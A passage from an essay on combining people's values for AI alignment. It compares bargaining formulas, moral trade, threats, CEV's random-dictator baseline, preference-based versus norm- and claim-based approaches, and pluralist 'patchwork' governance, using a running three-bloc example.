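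3.5U₁ + 3U₂ + U₃ = 37

so one more unit for Bloc 1 costs as much as 3.5 more for Bloc 3. On this scale fighting comes to 22, which leaves 15 to share out. The product is highest when each bloc receives a third of that, or 5. Converted back into the blocs' own utilities, these equal portions are gains of 1.4 for Bloc 1, 1.7 for Bloc 2 and 5 for Bloc 3.

Bloc 3 is the smallest and weakest of the three, but it gains the most because moving territory from Y to Z helps it a great deal and hurts Bloc 2 very little. Tomasik warns that with more than two parties, some may leave a general deal and make their own. Here, no two blocs could do better by joining forces against the third, if an alliance's chance of winning is the sum of its members' chances and a war still reduces each bloc's payoff by 2.

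### Another formula, and who counts as a party

Nash's last condition is the most disputed. Suppose Ann and Ben can have any utilities that add up to 2 or less, and both get 0 if they disagree. Nash's rule gives each of them 1. If Ben then loses every option that would give him more than 1, the rule still gives each of them 1, which is now Ben's maximum but half of Ann's.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two parties. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options let it get more at every level of utility for the other, without raising the other's maximum. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Ann's greatest gain is twice Ben's, so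 she would get 4/3 and he would get 2/3.

The same formula applies to the three blocs. Blocs 1, 2 and 3 could get at most 7.0, 8.75 and 7.8 respectively if the other two must each get at least what fighting would give them. Giving every bloc 41% of its greatest possible gain produces 39% X, 29% Y and 32% Z. Bloc 3 then gets 4.0, compared with 6.3 under Nash's solution.

The result also depends on who counts as one party. Nash's solution treats the blocs as equals, even though Bloc 1 has many more people than Bloc 3. If every person counted as a party, larger blocs would get larger portions of the gains. And if Bloc 1 split into two delegations that had the same wishes and would still fight on the same side, it would receive two portions instead of one.

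| Arrangement | X, Y, Z (%) | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | | 2.7 | 3.75 | 1.3 |
| Division by strength | 40, 35, 25 | 4.7 | 5.75 | 3.3 |
| Nash, one party per bloc | 40, 5, 55 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 39, 29, 32 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Nash, one party per person | 41, 17, 42 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.05 |
| Nash, two parties for Bloc 1 | 46, 13, 41 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.05 |

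Choosing a bargaining formula therefore means choosing a settlement, as choosing a voting rule did. Blocs 1 and 2 would argue for division by strength or Kalai–Smorodinsky, and Bloc 3 for Nash. This dispute is less dangerous than the one over voting rules, though, because every division in the table is better for every bloc than war, so a bloc that loses the argument still has a reason to accept the result.

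### Trade as a way of combining values

A bargaining formula still needs someone to collect everyone's utilities and compute the answer, while trade needs only two parties who both want to swap. What they will give up shows how strong their preferences are. Trade also lets people invent options, whereas a rule can only choose from the options it is given. If negotiators came up with a settlement worth 7 to every bloc, all three would prefer it to Nash's division.

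People can trade for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved. On a far larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might want the Milky Way to become a pleasant place for humans, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants to fill the universe with as much well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets nearly everything it wants.

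Differences between groups make such deals possible. Some groups may want habitable planets and others beautiful regions of space. Some may care about our own solar system while others don't mind where their resources are. Some may be less patient or more averse to risk than others. Groups can also share what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise, and each would get more from it than from taking half the resources for itself.

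Supporters of bargaining expect advanced AI to remove some current obstacles. Systems working for each party could search for good deals with almost no effort and write contracts that nobody could break. *Forethought*'s case for optimism depends heavily on those contracts, but nobody has yet built one that binds a party strong enough to ignore a court.

Trade between two parties can also hurt a third. Tomasik's example is factions that run learning programs which suffer. People who object could pay them to use slightly costlier programs that don't suffer, perhaps by giving up stars they would have controlled. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) lists things that could weaken the case for markets in the far future, including such side effects on others, market concentration and the cost of making deals.

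If this argument is right, moral trade should be more common than it is today. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that charities for and against gun control could each cut spending that offsets the other's and give the money to a cause both support. The balance between them would stay the same, and the shared cause would gain. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. He suggests that each side may overrate how much its own money achieves, or may not want to admit that the other side's money achieves more. Some donors may also give mainly to show which side they are on, and better negotiating tools would not change that.

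### Why trade fails when both sides want everything

Many deals work because one side needs only a small amount to be satisfied. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself. This requires only a tiny share of the universe's resources, so she would much rather have a deal that guarantees that share than a small chance of owning everything. Someone who values resources linearly, meaning that twice the resources would always be twice as satisfying, has no such reason to settle.

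Suppose Annie and Bob each control 50 galaxies. Annie wants as many shrines as possible to one god, Bob wants as many as possible to another, and any galaxy suits either purpose equally well. Every galaxy Annie gains is one Bob loses, and neither has anything to offer that the other values more. A fair coin toss for all 100 galaxies would be worth 50 to each, the same as keeping what they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Annie and Bob would gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with each other, even though Annie's and Bob's values look much more alike.

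The three blocs are in nearly the same position. Each bloc's utility rises in proportion to the share a settlement gives it, and all 15 units that Nash's solution divides come from avoiding the losses of war. If war caused no losses, fighting would be worth 4.7, 5.75 and 3.3 to the three blocs, and no settlement could make one better off than that without making another worse off. A weapon that made victory quick and free of these losses would therefore remove the blocs' reason to bargain, even if their chances of winning stayed the same.

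For some parties, fighting is better than any division. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. To that person, a 50% chance of winning all the available matter, M, is worth M²/2, while getting half of it for certain is worth (M/2)² = M²/4. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. He also notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a deal in which the other side concedes something it holds sacred.

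Moorhouse and MacAskill think linear values may become much more common. As people grow enormously rich, they satisfy their ordinary wants and turn to wants that can never be fully satisfied. These may be selfish, such as collecting galaxies or building more monuments than a rival. They guess that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 1 in 100 people with roughly linear preferences. Most of the others would then be competing with the altruists for the same resources, so what the altruists own before trade begins would matter more than how well they trade.

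Even so, they think that partial moral agreement followed by trade is the most likely route to a very good future. Peace requires less. Because war is destructive, even groups with linear values can find a division of resources that each prefers to fighting.

### Bargains follow power

The most common moral objection to bargaining is that it rewards the strong. Tomasik accepts that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power". If an advantage in AI raised Bloc 1's chance of victory to 70%, leaving the others 20% and 10%, fighting would be worth 5.4 to Bloc 1, 0.9 to Bloc 2 and 0.4 to Bloc 3. Nash's solution would then be 69% X and 31% Z, worth 6.9, 2.8 and 4.5 respectively. Bloc 2 would lose nearly half of what it had, although nobody's wishes had changed.

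One reply is that a settlement that ignores power will not last. Bloc 1 would reject the earlier division, which gives it 4.1, if it expected 5.4 from a war. Power also sets only the minimum each party will accept. With the original chances of winning, Bloc 3 gets 6.3 under Nash's rule even though it is the weakest. The reply is less convincing when power shifts quickly, because a party has reason to delay if it expects to be stronger next year and to insist on a deal at once if it expects to be weaker.

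Forethought's essay gives another reason why timing matters. Nash bargaining today might satisfy many people with goods they soon have enough of. Once very rich, the same people would be much harder to satisfy, because they would care mainly about wants that grow with their wealth.

Bargaining may entirely leave out those with no power, who always include animals and people not yet born. Suppose Bloc 3 cannot fight, so Blocs 1 and 2 bargain alone. Both prefer Y to Z, so they drop Z and divide the world almost equally between X and Y. They get utilities of 6.1 and 4.9, while Bloc 3's utility falls from 6.3 to 1.0.

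Defenders of bargaining answer that some of the bargaining parties may care about those who are absent. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of conscious digital beings and improving it is cheap, the minority who care could buy large improvements. The protection of the powerless then depends on how much their sympathisers own and what else they want to buy. A majority could also ban the trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, compares such a ban to bans on psychedelic drugs, which by a hedonist's standards may outlaw some of the best things money can buy.

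### Threats

A party can also improve its deal by making disagreement worse for another party. Suppose Bloc 1 builds a weapon that would not change its chance of winning but would increase the damage war would do to Bloc 3 from 2 to 3, leaving fighting worth only 0.3 to Bloc 3. Under Nash's solution, Bloc 3's utility would fall from 6.3 to 5.6 and Bloc 1's would rise from 4.1 to 4.2. Bloc 1 would gain from the weapon without using it, and Bloc 3 would lose seven times as much as Bloc 1 gained.

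Nash's later work allowed for this. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the version he published in 1953, each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail. The parties therefore choose the disagreement point as well as the agreement, and each has a reason to make the disagreement point as painful as possible for the other, relative to its own losses.

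Threats are worst when they target what someone cares about. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will think the world worse than if Alice had never existed. If producing suffering takes few resources, or if suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, then carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Decent people may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

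The natural remedy is to calculate the disagreement point as if nobody had made any threats. Bloc 1 would then gain nothing from its new weapon. But someone has to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to deal, and a party that has already built the weapon may not accept a baseline that ignores it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

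### Choosing the baseline for deep democracy

If the baseline doesn't come from an actual conflict, the designers have to choose it. John proposes what he calls deep democracy, aligning AI to a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. In the online discussion of his post, he favoured something like Nash bargaining, in which people rate outcomes from 1 to 10 and the outcome whose ratings have the highest product wins. He wanted one bargain over everything instead of a separate one for each issue. Someone who cares a lot about wild animals but not at all about another cause could then concede on that cause in return for help with the animals.

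A reader who had used Nash bargaining in a model parliament of moral views replied that the results depended heavily on the baseline. Suppose one view counts everyone's suffering and another counts only the interests of its own community. Compared with the world's present course, option A is worth 2 to the first view and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. B wins because its product is larger (4 × 6 = 24, against 2 × 10 = 20). Suppose the baseline is instead the worst possible world, which is 10,000 units worse than the present course on the first view's scale and only 2 units worse on the second's. A then wins, because it scores 10,002 × 12, or about 120,000, and B scores 10,004 × 8, or about 80,000.

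The view that stood to lose most in the worst world lost influence, because the difference between 2 and 4 hardly matters next to 10,000. The reader also reported that when each view could keep and spend its own share of the budget, views rarely bargained, because each preferred its own projects to any compromise. A neutral zero produced more compromises, but many views would have preferred to take their share and leave.

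John agreed that choosing a baseline was a problem and said he hadn't thought much about it. He also saw that if the baseline isn't what people could actually get on their own, some will have no reason to take part. Another critic thought that trade already combines preferences in a fine-grained way, and that large transfers of wealth to the poor might be better than a central process with a monopoly on force. The transfers would give the powerless something to bargain with, but those who now hold the wealth would have to agree to them or be forced to.

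### Delegates who want others to suffer

A baseline that gives everyone an equal chance of control can give great power to people who want to hurt others, even though it seems fair. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found this flaw in a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and knew themselves better, where those wants agree. In this version, a delegate represents each person's improved wishes in a parliament. The delegates negotiate as if a random draw among their votes would decide the outcome, but they never hold the draw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this method in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

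Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. Suppose they are one person in a million, and give the outcomes these utilities:

| Outcome | Each heretic | Each fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| A good future | 1 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment of all heretics | −1 | 1 |
| The maximum punishment | −10,000,000 | 900,000 |

If the heretics all vote for the good future and the fanatics for the maximum punishment, the imagined draw is worth about 1 − 10 = −9 to a heretic and 0.9 to a fanatic. Both would do better with the lesser punishment for certain, which is worth −1 to a heretic and 1 to a fanatic. The fanatics will also refuse any deal that gives the lesser punishment less than a 90% chance. The heretics' delegates therefore vote to punish the people they represent, because this is better for the heretics than the draw.

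The lesser punishment could still be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse. The fanatics don't need to bluff or threaten anyone, because they vote for what they really want. The problem also doesn't require billions of people or extreme torture. A reviewer of the post suggested that one sadist in a group of five, choosing between cake and spanking, could cause it on a small scale.

The online encyclopedia Arbital had described this version of the parliament in its entry on CEV, but later accepted the criticism. According to a note there, quoted in a review of Cederborg's post, the random-dictator baseline gives people who want to reverse others' preferences an "outsized and potentially fatal amount of power".

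Without the imagined draw, even a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg suggests keeping the draw and limiting which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless it expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person agreed to its being counted. It would therefore exclude the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before negotiations began.

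This in effect gives each person a veto over certain preferences about them, so someone must decide which preferences are about Steve and which are only about the world he lives in. Sen's example of the prude and the lewd man raised the same question. A fanatic could also claim that punishment is good for the heretic's soul, as many people have sincerely believed. But the rule doesn't have to settle every such case to be worth having, since almost any ordinary reading of "well-being" would exclude the torture in Cederborg's example.

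Bargaining from what would actually happen in a conflict avoids the worst of the problem as long as the fanatics are weak. Without special weapons, one person in a million has much less than a one-in-a-million chance of conquering the world. If advanced technology let small groups do immense damage, their real bargaining position could resemble the one the imaginary draw gives them.

### Whether people prefer the sum or the product

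*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides some evidence on which formula people find fairer. Adults in the United States were asked to imagine that a local health department wanted advice. Each question described three equally large groups and three proposals, such as ways of cutting the cost of a medical visit, and asked which proposal was the "best compromise". In a typical question, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. Adding the savings ranks the first proposal higher, by 203 to 153, while multiplying them ranks the second higher, by 132,651 to 10,201.

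In the main set of questions, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, so Moore and colleagues deliberately included such cases. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas matched the sums, a chart whose volumes matched the products, or both. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to questions on which the formulas disagreed.

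| | Chose the product's answer | Chose the sum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| With one or both charts | 67–76% | 11–18% |

Random guessing would have picked each answer 33% of the time. People favoured the product even when they saw only the chart designed to favour the sum. They also preferred the product to a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible, and to sums with a penalty for inequality, wherever those rules gave different answers.

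The questions were hard without charts. When both formulas recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) picked it when people saw only numbers, compared with 64–76% when they saw charts. When the formulas disagreed, answers from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 favored the product even more strongly than people's did. But when the formulas agreed, GPT-4 often chose something else, so its answers may not have come from the same reasoning as people's.

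Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of formula would matter in existing collections of moral judgements. The formulas disagreed on 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in a set of everyday dilemmas, and on 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) in a set about whom self-driving cars should spare. These rates depend heavily on how judgements are turned into numbers. When Moore and colleagues drew benefits at random from 1 to 101, the formulas disagreed on 17% of cases.

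The experiment supports multiplying over adding, but it is weaker evidence about Nash's full solution. It multiplied the groups' whole benefits instead of their gains over what they could get by refusing, and all three groups had the same size and bargaining power. The word "compromise" may also have led participants to favour proposals that gave every group something. The participants were judging a health budget from outside, with nothing of their own to lose and no option of fighting for more.

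## The view that preferences are the wrong thing to combine

Voting rules, weighted sums and bargaining formulas all start from what people want. Some critics think it is a mistake to take those wants as given. If a person's preferences depend on deeper values, on habits or on how a question was phrased, even a fairer rule may still combine the wrong things.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues broadly against treating preferences as the thing to combine. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, that these preferences often have gaps, and that the values behind them sometimes can't be measured on a common scale. It proposes that each AI system follow norms that suit its role, such as driver or personal assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system could agree to.

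### Where preferences come from

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as safety, beauty and fairness, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then chooses. A ballot records only the choice. Suppose a woman and a man both vote to dam a valley, she because the town lacks electricity and he because his brother would get a job on the site. If solar power became cheap, she might change her mind and he wouldn't, but a system given only their votes could not predict this difference.

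The wording of a question can also change which standards people apply. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say yes when asked whether they would personally enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. If asked whether a developer should release such a model, the same users might think about the writers and the law and say no. Adding up the first set of answers would measure enjoyment rather than views about what should happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto here.

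People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. Someone who has always been poor or oppressed may stop wanting what others take for granted, so a single vote on a permanent settlement could make the effects of past deprivation permanent. And a machine designed to satisfy people's preferences can succeed by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

Supporters of aggregation can answer that the rule should use informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. That would correct mistakes, but what people want can also change for reasons other than learning facts. A person who takes up a new way of life may come to value different things without being better informed, and there is then no single set of informed preferences to count.

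### When a small improvement changes nothing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better.

That could mean that she finds the two options equally good. If so, a small improvement to one of them, such as an extra $500 a year in the new country, would be enough to make her move. But she may well be as torn as before, in which case she neither prefers one option nor ranks them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and philosophers call the values behind it incommensurable.

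No utility function can represent such a gap. If staying and moving are both worth 50, then moving with the extra $500 is worth more than 50, so it beats staying. If they are worth different amounts, one of them was already better without the $500.

Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum assumes that people can rank all gambles, so gaps in their rankings undermine it. Suppose Bloc 2 still ranks the settlements Y, Z, X but cannot always compare Z with a gamble between Y and X. It prefers Z if the gamble gives Y less than a 30% chance and prefers the gamble if Y's chance is above 90%, but in between it can't rank the two. Its utility for Z is then a range from 3 to 9 instead of a single 9, and Z's total runs from 355 to 565. Y still cannot win, because its total is 430 and X's is 450. But X's total lies inside Z's range, so the sum does not determine whether X or Z is better.

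Decision theorists have an argument against leaving such gaps. Suppose the emigrant holds a visa that comes with the extra $500. She swaps it for the right to stay, then swaps that for an ordinary visa, since she has no preference between the options in either swap. She ends up with a visa but without the $500, which is worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen's reply that she can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap without having to fill the gap.

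A single score can still be useful when some values are incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept one for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade quality against cost. A group with a deadline must also choose something, and a gap in its ranking of the options does not help it choose. But where such gaps exist, a precise total may come from a questionnaire that required people to give precise answers.

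### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences* leaves open how a machine should represent values if rankings capture too little. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which is about aligning AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation algorithm, then a count of daily active users for the company, and then quarterly revenue in the market, until nobody is measuring connection.

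One proposal is to use thick models of value, which would record people's reasons as well as their choices. In philosophy, a thick concept such as "honest" or "cruel" both describes and evaluates, while a thin one such as "better" only evaluates. In a dispute over online speech, a ranking would show that one group prefers free speech to moderation and another prefers the reverse, as if they had different tastes in food. A thick model would add that the first group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and that the second wants limits because it puts dignity and safety first. Each group could then question the other's reasons or look for a policy that serves both.

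Thick models would also try to separate values from other causes of behaviour. Someone who ranks a career above relationships may be ambitious or giving in to family pressure, and their preference ranking is the same either way. Thick models would represent shared norms too, such as keeping promises, which a list of individual wishes captures badly.

The reasons behind a preference could matter a lot in a peace negotiation. Bloc 1 gives Z a utility of 0. If it objects only to a clause that would put its courts under foreign judges, a negotiator who knew this could remove the clause. If it regards the whole settlement as sacrilege, no redrafting will help. Neither the ranking nor the utility of 0 distinguishes these cases.

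Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. A harder problem is who decides what counts as a value. They want models to distinguish things that "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions. But that test comes close to a majority vote. Outsiders may see social pressure in a strict religious community, whose members may think the outsiders are addicted to shopping.

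They answer that economists who try to clean up preferences already make these judgements when they decide what counts as full information or as an addiction. That is true and a good reason to make the judgements openly, but it does not help two blocs that judge differently.

### Norms that everyone could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate norms instead of having a formula combine their preferences. They call this contractualist because they judge a norm by whether the people it affects could agree to it. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road without working out whose journey matters most. An AI personal assistant would help its user but refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

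Such norms are easier to apply than a sum of everyone's utilities, because a system needs to learn a limited set of constraints instead of billions of preferences. They also don't depend on a benevolent planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer with a realistic chance of building a machine to serve all humanity impartially would have an incentive to do so, and expect an attempt would more likely impose its creators' values. They also cite the old economic argument that central planning is too complex to compute. That argument is weaker if AI becomes capable enough to carry out whatever humanity decides, but the incentive problem remains.

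Contractualists disagree about what makes an agreement fair. Some require only that everyone gain relative to a fair starting point, which makes the theory a kind of bargaining with a morally chosen baseline. Others require that a norm be justified by reasons nobody could reasonably reject, even if it does not benefit everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second version, which protects the weak better but does not stop a bloc with an army from rejecting a norm unreasonably.

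### How a claim differs from a desire

The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already argued for principles over preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He wrote that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than for the true morality. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Gabriel and Keeling think it is not enough for an AI system to follow people's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. They say those standards give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would align systems with principles produced by a fair process.

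A desire is a fact about what someone wants, whereas philosophers generally use "claim" to mean something that others owe a person, and there must be a reason they owe it. Suppose a bankrupt firm has $90,000 left and owes Ann $100,000 and Ben $50,000. Carl may want the money more than either of them, but he has no claim because the firm owes him nothing. Dividing the money in proportion to the debts gives Ann $60,000 and Ben $30,000, however much each would enjoy it, while maximizing total utility might mean giving it all to Carl.

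Working from claims would exclude some of the wishes that caused trouble for other methods. Cederborg's fanatics sincerely want to punish heretics, but nobody owes them that. Neither man in Sen's example has a claim over what the other reads. Claims also don't depend on a group's power. When Bloc 3 could not fight, the other two blocs made a bargain that left it with a utility of 1.0, but its people would still have had claims to fair treatment.

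Somebody still has to weigh the claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on value alignment, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *to be fair claims have amounts and strengths* (2023) adds that a claim's strength is separate from its amount. Suppose Ann's $100,000 was a speculative loan and Ben's $50,000 is unpaid wages, making his claim twice as strong as hers. Each would then get $45,000, which is 90% of what Ben is owed and 45% of what Ann is owed.

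The "twice" in that calculation has the same role as the weights in Harsanyi's sum. Ann and Ben would at least have to defend their figures with reasons others can examine, and neither could gain by claiming to want the money more. But when two nations claim the same land, one because of ancient settlement and the other because of long residence, each will have reasons, and the principle of proportion doesn't determine how strong each claim is.

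### A patchwork instead of one objective

Contractualists still hope for norms that everybody can endorse. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They instead assume that disagreement is permanent and ask how people can live together without agreeing on one ethics.

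Proponents of this view compare society to a quilt, an image borrowed from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities are the patches, each with its own norms, and courts, legislatures, negotiations and habits of compromise are the stitches. These proponents want AI systems to fit the context in which they work, communities to customise the systems they use, the norms to keep adapting, and many overlapping centres of authority to govern the systems. An assistant might then be blunt where people take bluntness for honesty, and indirect where they would find bluntness rude.

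Local norms often affect outsiders. One of Leibo and colleagues' examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Suppose the couple's AI assistant places the order and the baker's AI system handles sales. Each follows the norms of its own community, so the assistant treats the wedding like any other and the baker's system refuses the order. Neither system tries to work out which view of marriage is correct. Because the refusal affects people outside the baker's community, the dispute goes to a court with authority over both sides. The court might rule that the shop must sell any cake on its shelves to anyone, but need not write a message the baker objects to. Both systems would then follow the ruling, even if the communities still disagreed about marriage. If the ruling worked badly, a legislature could change it.

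People may comply with such a ruling because they consider the court legitimate, because the state will enforce it, because the system benefits them, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues give the example of the US federal government enforcing school desegregation against people who rejected it. They still defend widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, but as practical protections for coexistence rather than timeless truths.

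However, the federal government was much stronger than the people it overruled. The three blocs have no court above them unless their settlement creates one, and force can hold a patchwork together only when the parties being forced are too weak to wreck it. Leibo and colleagues also treat standards of evidence as local norms, which could be dangerous in an arms treaty. Two blocs that never agree about the soul still need to agree on what an inspector found in a warehouse. They might not need a shared theory of truth if they shared an inspection procedure, but they would have to agree on that procedure.

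### The same disagreement one level up

Someone has to choose the norms, constitutions and boundaries. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that principles might define what each party may fairly claim, but then asks who should set those principles. If the people set them, they will disagree, and someone must combine their preferences about norms instead of outcomes.

Suppose the three blocs choose among three constitutions, and everyone can foresee that each constitution will lead to a different settlement. Majority votes will then cycle, as they did when the blocs voted on voting rules.

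Drawing boundaries is no more neutral. Suppose the blocs live intermingled, and a border divides them into two communities that each vote between Y and Z. If the border splits every bloc in half, Y wins 75% of the vote on both sides. If it instead puts all of Bloc 3 together with half of Bloc 1, that community chooses Z, because its Z supporters make up 25% of the whole population and its Y supporters 20%. The other community chooses Y unanimously. Moving the border has put 45% of the people under Z, nearly half of them against their will, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

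Even an agreed list of principles leaves much undecided. For example, a medical chatbot may have to choose between telling a patient everything and not frightening him. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two collections of ratings of models' answers and argues that raters have too much unexamined freedom to decide which principle comes first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of such ratings the principles conflict or favour neither answer. So the parties could sign the same constitution and later find that they had understood it differently.

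Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the same objection applies more strongly to the weighted sum. It requires agreement on a scale that ranks every possible outcome and compares everyone's gains, which is surely harder to reach than agreement on a few norms. Where there is no actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This avoids much negotiation over details, but whoever works out the hypothetical agreement must assume a starting point and a standard of fairness, and the blocs could dispute both.

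A different reply relies on a fair procedure for choosing principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* looks to principles that people reach through fair social deliberation and actively endorse. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such principles. Researchers have already run experiments in which members of the public draft principles for AI.

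*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* puts less weight on agreeing beforehand. People often accept controversial safety decisions by unelected public health officials and car designers. According to the paper, they have good reason to do so when democratic institutions oversee the decisions and the decision-makers can give reasonable justifications that others can contest. An AI system could be accountable in the same way. People could then correct bad norms later, so they would not have to get everything right at the start. This approach also gives up on simple aggregation, which allows no such corrections.

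These replies do not stop the regress, but people can disagree less as they move up a level. The blocs that voted away all three vetoes, leaving everyone worse off, could all agree to a norm that each bloc keeps its veto. They share no such interest in any of the three constitutions, because each bloc knows which one favours it. Norms are therefore most useful where they protect everyone in much the same way, or where nobody can tell in advance who will gain.

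### Disputes that communities can and cannot divide

The patchwork works best when people care mainly about how they live themselves. Suppose each bloc gets territory in proportion to its population and adopts its favourite settlement there. If no bloc cares what happens in the others' territories, each gets a utility of 10, which none of the voting rules could achieve for all three. But if each bloc cares equally about every part of the world, the same division gives them utilities of only 4.7, 5.75 and 3.3.

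Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat disagreement over AI systems differently depending on how much the systems harm outsiders. Where a system barely affects anyone else, disagreement causes few problems, because each group can run its own. This covers much of ordinary life, including religious services, the language of schools and the manners of a chatbot. Where systems seriously harm outsiders, the researchers accept that disagreement could lead to destructive conflict or exploitation, and they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

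People also disagree about what counts as harm to an outsider. If a community mistreats its children, its animals or, one day, conscious programs, the victims live inside the border and may be unable to leave. Its neighbours may think they have a duty to step in, while the community calls this meddling. Under a claims-based theory, the neighbours can say they are speaking for someone who has a claim, but only if both sides accept that conscious programs, for example, can have claims.

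Other disputes need one answer for everybody. Suppose AI systems could set the planet's average temperature. Bloc 1 wants it one degree cooler, Bloc 2 wants no change, and Bloc 3 wants it one degree warmer. The blocs can't solve this by drawing borders, because they all share one global average. A majority vote can still settle this question if the blocs' preferences are single-peaked, because the present temperature would then beat both alternatives.

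A ban on a weapon that could destroy a neighbour is harder to arrange, because one community can defeat it by opting out. The others would need to inspect every territory, including those whose people voted against the ban, and be able to stop anyone who broke it.

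## Whether disagreement would shrink with knowledge and discussion

Some disputes that need one answer for everybody may rest on mistakes. If Bloc 1 wants a cooler planet only because it expects better harvests, but is wrong about them, a good forecast would end its quarrel with Bloc 2. Supporters of a simple rule can argue that most conflict is like this, so people who knew enough and had talked enough would largely agree, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. Critics expect people who accept all the same facts to keep wanting different things.

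Correcting one mistake could help the three blocs a great deal. Suppose Bloc 3 gives Y a utility of 0 because it believes Y would flood its coast, and engineers convince it that the coast is safe. If it then values Y at 6, the Condorcet cycle disappears. Y beats X by 60 to 40 and Z by 75 to 25, wins the Borda count with 135 points, and has the highest total utility, with 580 against 565 for Z. Only plurality still chooses X. But Bloc 1 has no such mistake to correct, and Y still gives it a utility of 2, less than the 2.7 it expects from a war.

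Learning can also increase disagreement. Starting from the original figures, if Bloc 2 studied Z more closely and came to value it at 3 instead of 9, the weighted sum would choose X, the settlement Bloc 2 likes least.

### What CEV would extrapolate

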